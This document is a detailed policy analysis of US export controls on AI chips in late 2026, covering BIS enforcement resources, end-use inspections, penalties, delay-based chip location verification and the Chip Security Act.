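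An ordinary rental before November 2026 was therefore probably lawful, unless the seller knew of a forbidden military use. A rental was less clearly lawful if the customer chose and fully financed the hardware. Criminal charges would be difficult in either case, because a defendant could cite BIS's opinions to show that the violation was not willful. Huang put the industry's position more strongly in the Senate, calling remote access "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole.

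### Reactions, and the Remote Access Security Act

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had long regarded renting computing power to Chinese companies as a loophole. In the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the rule as "an important step" that would help protect America's lead in AI. The title overstates what BIS did, because Chinese companies can still rent computing power in the United States, and elsewhere if they stay below the limit.

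Singapore responded cautiously at first, with its government reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore and Malaysia both have reason to object to the license requirement. It favors American companies over their own, and both countries had already acted against diversion, Singapore by bringing fraud charges and Malaysia by requiring permits to send chips onward. In the United States' view, those measures did not make up for its lack of control over which chips arrived in the two countries.

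Chip and cloud companies have a commercial interest in a higher threshold and a narrower definition of linked data centers. They can also argue that the rule will encourage smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1 million H100-equivalents abroad. If they replaced even a tenth of these with smuggled chips, smugglers would have to bring in another 100,000. But a large company such as Alibaba risks more by buying from smugglers than by renting, and it could turn to licensed H200s or Huawei's chips instead.

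The rule could also prove temporary. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes US policy as divided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls on chips and computing power, and predicts a course between the two. BIS can amend an interim final rule after the comment period, and could raise the threshold or grant licenses freely without repealing the rule.

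A law would be harder to undo. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. It would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS would then no longer have to treat a change of customers as a transfer of chips. It could also regulate a Chinese company's rental of chips in Virginia, which section 744.24 doesn't restrict because the chips aren't exported.

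## Inspections, staffing and penalties in late 2026

The November 2026 rule added license requirements for five countries and a limit on rented computing power, and BIS must now check whether buyers and data centers comply. In 2026 it had 299 enforcement positions and 25 officials abroad to police everything it controls, from machine tools to AI chips. Those numbers are growing, but auditors have found that BIS also has trouble choosing which shipments to inspect and acting on what its inspectors find.

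### Money and staff

| | Fiscal year 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | – | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | – | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | – | 12 | 25 | 65 |

*FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), gives the figures for 2026 and 2027. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, by his enforcement chief, Peters (2026), gives the 2025 budget. The positions for 2024 come from Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), and the figure of 12 officers abroad in June 2025 comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The later counts may refer to funded positions, some of them vacant. Kessler gave no breakdown by region, so it is unclear how many officials work in Southeast Asia,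 where most of the smuggling routes lead.

The administration asked for $450 million for the whole bureau in fiscal 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. But stopgap funding covered the government only until December 11, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to March 19, 2027. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's funding level, so the bureau will probably have to delay hiring most of the new agents.

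It is hard to judge whether 669 positions would be enough. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found in June 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS has also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should inspect, because it thinks a target would lead staff to rush.

### How an end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can visit a buyer before a shipment, in a pre-license check, or afterwards, in a post-shipment verification. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, or roughly 565 for each pre-license check. Until November 2026 it had little occasion to visit buyers in Malaysia or Singapore in advance, because most sales there needed no license, but the new license requirement gives it a reason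 to do so.

The fullest public account of the process is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023. Specialists in the United States choose the sites by searching shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky buyers and goods. BIS has guidelines for this, but most specialists the auditors interviewed did not mention using them, and one was unfamiliar with them. One specialist searched the past 12 months of shipments, and another searched the past five years.

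BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit through the US embassy. American officers have no police powers abroad, so they can't force entry. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would begin the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and bars the use of license exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS could add the company to the Entity List.

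Advance notice also gives a smuggler time to prepare, for instance by setting up replica servers or copying serial numbers. Congress may not solve this problem, although the defense bill that negotiators released in December 2026 includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version of the act, which lists "periodic on-site audits" as one of several safeguards the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that periodic visits need not be random or come at short notice, and the quoted wording requires neither.

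At the site, the officer compares the goods with the paperwork and collects photographs and documents. For AI servers, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends reading the serial numbers of a random sample, testing whether the machines run and looking for stickers that have been moved. It also recommends that inspectors confirm the identity of the people showing them around. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

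Even a careful inspection shows only what is in the building that day. The owner can ship the servers to China a month later, and counting them doesn't reveal who is using them over a network.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS or an auditor pick a few chips at random and require the owner to send them back at short notice. Replicas would fail this test, because an owner who had sold the real chips to China could not produce them. But honest owners would have to take working servers apart, so the method suits small samples.

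### What happens after the visit

The officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the goods are in order, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate or was not at its address. Front companies are likely to be rated unverified. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, officers rated 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, almost 20% in all. BIS cites this as evidence that the checks work.

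Follow-up was less reliable. BIS is supposed to add every unverified company to an internal watch list within days, so that officials examine its next license application more closely. BIS had left out 15 of the 94 and took 706 days to add one other. One company supposedly in Hong Kong had no premises there and ignored BIS's request. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

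The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports similar gaps in China and Hong Kong. Of 642 verifications from fiscal 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open, and nobody had made the visit for 23 of those. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

### Checks compared with chips

In fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 shipments to China and Hong Kong for verification, out of 1,786,369 exports, or about one in 10,300. BIS objected to such comparisons in its reply to the Russia audit, because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm products, pose little risk. The objection is fair, so a ratio based on AI chips is more useful.

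BIS approved 879,868 AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. If exporters delivered them all and BIS devoted 174 visits a year to them alone, each visit would have to cover about 5,060 chips, or 630 eight-chip servers. That would be feasible if most of the chips were in large data centers, where inspectors can check a sample, but BIS also needs those visits for other goods.

Inspectors can detect missing servers much faster by checking a random sample. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, as counted from customs records, would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. An inspector who spent five minutes on each server would need about 177 working days. If 1% of the servers were missing, a random sample of 229 would have a 90% chance of including at least one missing server, and checking the sample would take about two and a half days.

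Small buyers take much more work to check. If 229 companies each owned one server, the same sample would take 229 visits. Officers abroad made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 135 for each of the 12 officers Axios counted. At that pace, 25 officers could make about 3,400 checks a year and 65 could make about 8,800. Those totals would cover all controlled goods in all countries.

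### Joining the records

To sample a company's servers, an inspector needs a list of what should be there. BIS can draw on several kinds of records, but none is complete.

| Record | What it contains | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export declarations | Goods, value and consignee | Normally omit shipments from Taiwan straight to Asia |
| License applications | Buyer, user and quantity | Cover only sales that need a license |
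| Sellers' files | Serial numbers and first buyer | Often end at the first sale |
| Other countries' customs data | Declared imports and exports | Depend on access and honest descriptions |
| Data-center inventories | Chips now on site | Most operators don't have to keep or report them |

Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show cumulative shipments, not current stock. The records could therefore help enforce a limit on yearly purchases, but enforcing a ceiling on what a company has installed would require inventories.

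Enforcing even a purchase limit requires combining these sources. Suppose a customer may buy 1,700 H100s a year. It orders 800 from a server maker in California and 800 from a factory in Taiwan, and its Malaysian subsidiary buys another 800 under a different name. The total is 2,400, but no single record shows more than 800. BIS would have to match the American declaration with the Taiwanese seller's files and find out who owns the subsidiary. If the first 800 later moved from Malaysia to Indonesia, customs data could count them twice unless someone compared serial numbers.

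BIS's systems are poorly suited to this work. Its case-management software can't merge data from several sources, so specialists compare spreadsheets by hand. The auditors also found that 111 of the 157 end-use checks they reviewed lacked shipping records or other evidence in the central system. For seven, specialists couldn't even find the officer's report. An official might have to ask several colleagues to find out what a company had received and whether anyone had seen it. BIS plans to replace the software and says it is working on automated tools, as funding allows.

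The November rule requires reports on sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries, and these will fill a small part of the gap. Reexporters must file them too, according to Morrison Foerster, so the reports should also cover servers shipped directly from Taiwan.

### Fines and prison terms

A person who willfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. An eight-chip server costs more than half of $374,000, so the maximum for AI servers is nearly always twice the transaction's value.

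Peters called these fines too low to deter violations and contrasted them with the $1.2 million maximum per transaction for illegal arms exports. But that flat amount would exceed the present limit only for sales below $600,000. The present maximum for the $120 million sale through Malaysia that The Information reported in 2024 would be $240 million. If the intermediaries made $28 million to $40 million, they would lose money on average once their chance of paying the full fine exceeded 12 to 17%. A higher maximum would make little difference to a shell company with no assets, and BIS would deter more violations by raising the chance that someone pays the fine.

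The fines it has actually imposed have risen steeply. Civil and criminal penalties came to $324 million in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. But the largest civil penalties that Kessler and Peters cited to Congress did not involve AI chips:

- $252 million for Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment
- $95 million for Cadence Design Systems, over chip-design software
- $36 million for Bosch, over electronics and automotive software.

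Cadence alone accounted for 88% of the civil penalties in 2025, so the annual total says little about how many violators BIS catches.

The known punishments in AI chip cases are smaller. A defendant in California received a year and a day in prison in June 2026, and the government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in Operation Gatekeeper. The average prison sentence for the 65 convictions from BIS investigations in fiscal 2025 was 41 months. That average is a rough guide, because it includes companies, which can't go to prison, and a cocaine trafficker who received 16 years.

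### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List without proving a crime. It added 142 names in 2025. A listing applies to a named company, and its owners can register another company within days.

BIS tried to close part of this gap on September 30, 2025, with a rule that applies the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. That November, it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to the US-China trade truce, which suggests that the rule's future will depend at least as much on diplomacy as on the needs of enforcement.

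For advanced AI chips, the headquarters test already covers most subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The affiliates rule would matter more for blacklisted companies based outside China. For example, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, but while the affiliates rule is suspended, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary faces the same restrictions only if BIS lists it too. Neither rule would stop a smuggler who hides a company's ownership.

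### Rewards for whistleblowers

People inside a smuggling scheme often know what inspectors can't see. In Operation Gatekeeper, warehouse workers allegedly replaced the labels on Nvidia chips, and any of them could have reported it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give informants 10 to 30% of the fines that BIS collects with their help. An informant whose tip led to a $10 million fine would receive $1 million to $3 million, far more than a warehouse worker or courier is likely to make from smuggling.

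The reward depends on the violator being able to pay a fine, so an employee of a large server maker would have a strong incentive to come forward, but a broker's assistant in Kuala Lumpur might get nothing for exposing a shell company with no assets. Rewards would also attract weak tips, and Kessler says BIS's agents already have more leads than they can handle.

### The dispute over remedies

The administration mainly wants more staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal 2025, BIS spent $87 million on enforcement and brought in $192 million in penalties. But most large fines come from established companies that can afford them. If BIS sets out to maximize revenue, its agents will have little reason to pursue shell companies that move chips.

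The inspector general's findings support spending on data first, since new officers would otherwise visit sites that specialists had picked by the same inconsistent methods. The advocacy group ARI (2026) asked for both more officers and better technology. These aims partly complement each other, because software that finds a shared address among 40 new companies is useful only if someone can visit the address.

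Avellar and Grunewald would shift more of the work to sellers and private auditors because they doubt that even $450 million would close BIS's resource gap. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know of its plans. Under the proposal, auditors accredited by BIS could inspect data centers and review how sellers screen their customers. But an auditor paid by the seller might avoid finding problems. Prosecutors say one Supermicro manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor, so BIS would have to choose the auditors itself or repeat some of their inspections.

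BIS could also control fewer sales, for example by exempting very small orders, and examine the rest more closely. Without such an exemption, it needs enough licensing officers to review the new applications from Southeast Asia and Brazil. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes the 2027 request for neglecting licensing and guidance. The administration drafted the request before the November rule. The request would add 370 positions for enforcement but only 38 on the licensing side, and the engineers and technical experts in those 38 positions would mainly support enforcement cases.

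## Checking where a chip is: location verification

An end-use check shows what is in a building on the day of the visit, while a chip that is running and connected to a network can supply evidence of its location at any time, without an inspector. The leading method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. Nvidia has been building software that works this way, and in December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that could require some form of location check.

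### How a delay-based check works

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature proves which chip replied, and because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance. The server also times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second and have to go both ways, so

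maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. For a server in Singapore, that rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, and the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fiber, but even at that speed the limit would be 1,500 km.

In practice, replies take longer than the distance requires, because cables don't run straight and every router and computer on the way adds time. Each extra millisecond loosens the limit by 100 km. A chip in Johor, 30 km from Singapore, could in theory reply in 0.3 milliseconds. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds, the limit is 1,200 km, which still rules out Hong Kong. If it takes 30, the limit is 3,000 km and the check proves very little. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because delays can only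 make a chip seem farther away than it is.

More servers narrow the area. Suppose servers in Singapore and Bangkok, about 1,430 km apart, each get a reply from the chip within 8 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 800 km of both cities, in a lens-shaped area about 170 km wide and 720 km long. A third server, for example in Ho Chi Minh City, could rule out one end of the lens.

The method works best where the forbidden country is far away. Taiwan is only about 130 km from mainland China at the narrowest point, so a chip that replies to a server in Taipei in 10 milliseconds could still be in Shenzhen or Shanghai.

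The calculation also assumes that the key has stayed inside the chip and that the server reports its measurements accurately. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who gained control of a server could falsify them. They add that an owner with unusually fast connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. That owner could not send signals faster than the physical limit, but could mislead an inspector who estimated distance from typical internet delays. They recommend placing many servers near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular site.

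### Readiness and cost

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers delay-based checks the most promising approach. They are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, which contains the necessary key and signing functions.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based ways of overseeing AI computing by how close they are to use. Software checks of a chip's location are rated "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. Versions built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering, still need research and development, as does "region locking", which would disable a chip that can't prove where it is. Ansari also considers region locking politically speculative, because many governments would refuse to depend on chips that another country could switch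 off.

The cost of the software version is uncertain but low. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Ansari puts the total at less than $1 million over several years. Both attribute their figures to the same IAPS researchers, so one may have misread the source. Even $12.5 million a year would be about $14 for each of the 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026.

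The technology may be easier to get right than the enforcement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe adding location functions to a chip's firmware as a "tame" technical problem, with clear criteria for success, and enforcing export controls as a "wicked" problem, in which each solution can create new difficulties.

### Other ways to check a location

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten verification methods that they think BIS, sellers or auditors could introduce within about a year. Six concern the chip's location.

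| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
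| Delay-based check | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The other four concern the buyer and its customers. Avellar and Grunewald give a medium effectiveness rating to stricter customer checks, audits of those checks and audits of cloud providers, and a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business.

These ratings are judgments, not test results. "High" is supposed to mean that a method is hard to evade even for a well-funded, state-linked group, which seems generous for delay-based checks given the weaknesses that Avellar and Grunewald themselves list. They recommend using delay-based checks as a continuous first screen, video as periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk buyers or suspicious results. Video needs safeguards because AI can now generate convincing live footage of a server hall. An auditor can make faking harder by giving unpredictable instructions,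 such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a partly different result. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. CSET judged that mailing chips in for inspection was not secure enough, although Avellar and Grunewald rate their version of this method as highly effective. Their version gives the owner only 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a place such as a US embassy, which may explain some of the difference.

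CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. In every one, delay-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Feldgoise still said delay-based checks have serious limitations and recommended supplementing them with inspections.

No delay-based method can locate a chip during shipping, because a boxed chip can't respond to a signal. US officials have used a simpler method for this stage, secretly putting location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

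### 5G CATS: a radio on the chip

Variation in honest reply times is a serious problem for any timed check. The verifier must set its time limit high enough to accept the slowest honest reply. If most honest replies are faster, a chip in a forbidden country could still reply within the limit, even though its signals travel farther. Each millisecond between a typical honest reply and the limit allows for about 100 km of extra distance.

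Rajaraman and colleagues designed 5G CATS to reduce this slack. Their design would put a 5G mobile radio and the signing hardware in the same package as the processor. Each approved data center would have its own small mobile cell, run by a licensed carrier rather than the chip's owner. The reply would then bypass the owner's computers and network equipment, and the verifier could ask the carrier which cell the chip was connected to. The cell would use a type of 5G service meant for tasks such as remote surgery, which need short, predictable delays.

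Rajaraman and colleagues compared this design with ordinary 5G in a simulation. They ran 20,000 checks of honest chips on each system, then added delays to imitate chips farther away.

| | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Gap between fastest honest reply and time limit | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Extra distance the gap could hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
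| Extra distance at which the verifier rejected every reply | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The 3,928 km estimate for ordinary 5G is pessimistic because it depends on the two fastest replies out of 20,000. Even so, ordinary 5G almost never detected an extra 1,000 km.

The design could also stop a chip from working. An earlier proposal would permanently erase a chip's key after one failed check. But the time limit rejects about one in 1,000 replies from chips that are where they should be, so such a chip would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks. In Rajaraman and colleagues' simulated results, that rule disabled 11 of 20 correctly located chips. Their design instead lets a chip run for a short "lease" after each successful check. If a check fails, the chip pauses when the lease runs out and resumes after the next success. The verifier flags a chip that fails nine of its last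 1,000 checks. This rule flagged none of the correctly located chips and all 20 that were an extra 100 km away.

Nobody has built the system. The simulation covered one chip per cell with no other traffic, whereas a real cell might serve thousands. It also left out the check against the carrier's records and two of the features that should make replies faster. Because the radio has to be in the chip's package, the design can't be used on chips already sold. On-chip meters would also require new hardware, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the new chips to become common.

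### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software to estimate a chip's location. The software measures communication delays between the chip and servers run by Nvidia, and was to appear first on Blackwell chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It is part of a service that helps data-center operators monitor their chips.

Operators choose whether to install the program that sends the reports and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can disable or remove it. Neither paper says how many operators have installed it. The program could help an honest company find a stolen server or prove to BIS that its chips are where they should be. A smuggler has no reason to install it, so BIS would learn little from a missing report unless installation were a condition of sale.

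Nvidia has been reluctant to support such a condition in public. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, says the company's representatives were more positive in private. Foster said their reaction to technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. Its own software makes the account plausible.

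### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required chips classified under 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. It also required exporters to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

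The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the indictment of Supermicro's cofounder the week before had given the bill new urgency.

The revised version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The requirement would apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible when the law passed. The department could choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Rehman points out that inspections alone could satisfy this wording, and Newsroom America lists company statements among the options. The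 act might therefore lead to timed checks on every exported chip, or to little more than extra paperwork.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. This is small compared with BIS's 2026 enforcement budget of $122 million, which suggests that the budget office did not expect the government to build a large tracking system itself.

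In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add the act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defense bill. One of the other two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text came out on December 8 and that the House could vote that week. As of December 9, neither chamber had held its final vote. Negotiators may have changed the committee's wording.

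### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software weaken the claim that location checks are infeasible. The word "untested" is fairer, because a prototype doesn't show how location checks would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to defeat the checks.

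Location verification also raises a security concern, because any function that answers messages from outside gives hackers another possible way in. Some operators keep sensitive machines off the internet for that reason. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the risk by giving the location function only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip. Some risk would remain, and a flaw in firmware installed on every exported chip would affect all of their owners.

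How much privacy a buyer loses depends on what the software reports. A timed check reveals only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometers of a server, and the buyer has usually already given the seller a more precise address. Software that also reports how busy each chip is could reveal much more about a company's work.

Chip makers also worry that foreign customers will avoid products that report to an American company or agency. The original bill's findings, preserved in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), suggest the opposite, because officials who could detect smuggling more easily might relax other controls and let partner countries receive larger shipments faster. A data-center company in Malaysia, which has needed a license for every order since November 2026, might accept location checks in return for quicker approval. But the bill as introduced only mentions this possibility,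 so a buyer couldn't rely on it.

China has treated tracking proposals as evidence of hidden access. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back door" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A year later Beijing called the plan to add the three chip bills to the defense bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A timed check doesn't need to read a customer's data or control the chip. However, region locking and the leases in 5G CATS would let someone outside the data center stop its chips, so foreign buyers have some reason to ask what a later update might add.

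The most serious practical objection is that an owner can keep a chip offline. A chip that doesn't respond can't be located, and it may be broken, in storage or on a closed network. At the 5% annual failure rate that CNAS estimated for A100s, an honest operator with 10,000 chips would have about 500 stop responding every year. The servers that inspectors reportedly found in sealed crates at Megaspeed would not have responded either. Supporters can reply that a missing response is still a useful lead, because inspectors would know which serial numbers to ask for. An owner could show them broken chips but not chips that had been sold to China.

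Nvidia's argument that no such measures are needed is also weaker now. Jensen Huang told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that he believed chips were being smuggled, reversing his 2025 denial, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026).

### What location checks would add to a limit per customer

Location checks would help most in enforcing a limit on how many chips a customer has installed, because they show which chips are still running in roughly the right place. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur is allowed 1,700 H100s and has bought exactly that many. If 1,620 reply quickly to a nearby server and 80 don't answer, BIS can ask to see those 80. But to do this, BIS needs a register that links each chip to its owner.

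A yearly purchase limit, such as the one in License Exception LPP, counts deliveries, regardless of what happens to the chips afterwards. Location checks could expose some of the buyers who abused the limit, though they would not improve the count. If twelve shell companies each bought 1,700 H100s for a customer in Shenzhen, 20,400 chips would stop responding or respond too slowly, giving investigators a reason to compare the companies. But if the companies installed all the chips in one building in Johor and rented them to a single developer, every chip would pass the check, which is accurate only to hundreds of kilometers and can't show that the chips are in the same building.

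The checks would also help little with H200s that BIS has licensed for China. The nearest trusted servers would probably be in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, too far away for a timed reply to show whether a chip was in Tencent's data center or in a military laboratory in the same city.

Knowing exactly where a chip is doesn't identify who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba's subsidiary could have passed every location check.

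To enforce the November 2026 limit on rented computing power, BIS would need the operators' customer records. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud providers report twice a year how much computing each customer has used. This amount is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. Testing the limit of 12 million TPP would require a finer breakdown, because the limit applies to computing power available at one time. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year uses about as much computing as one that rents 8,400 for a month, but only the second exceeds the limit.
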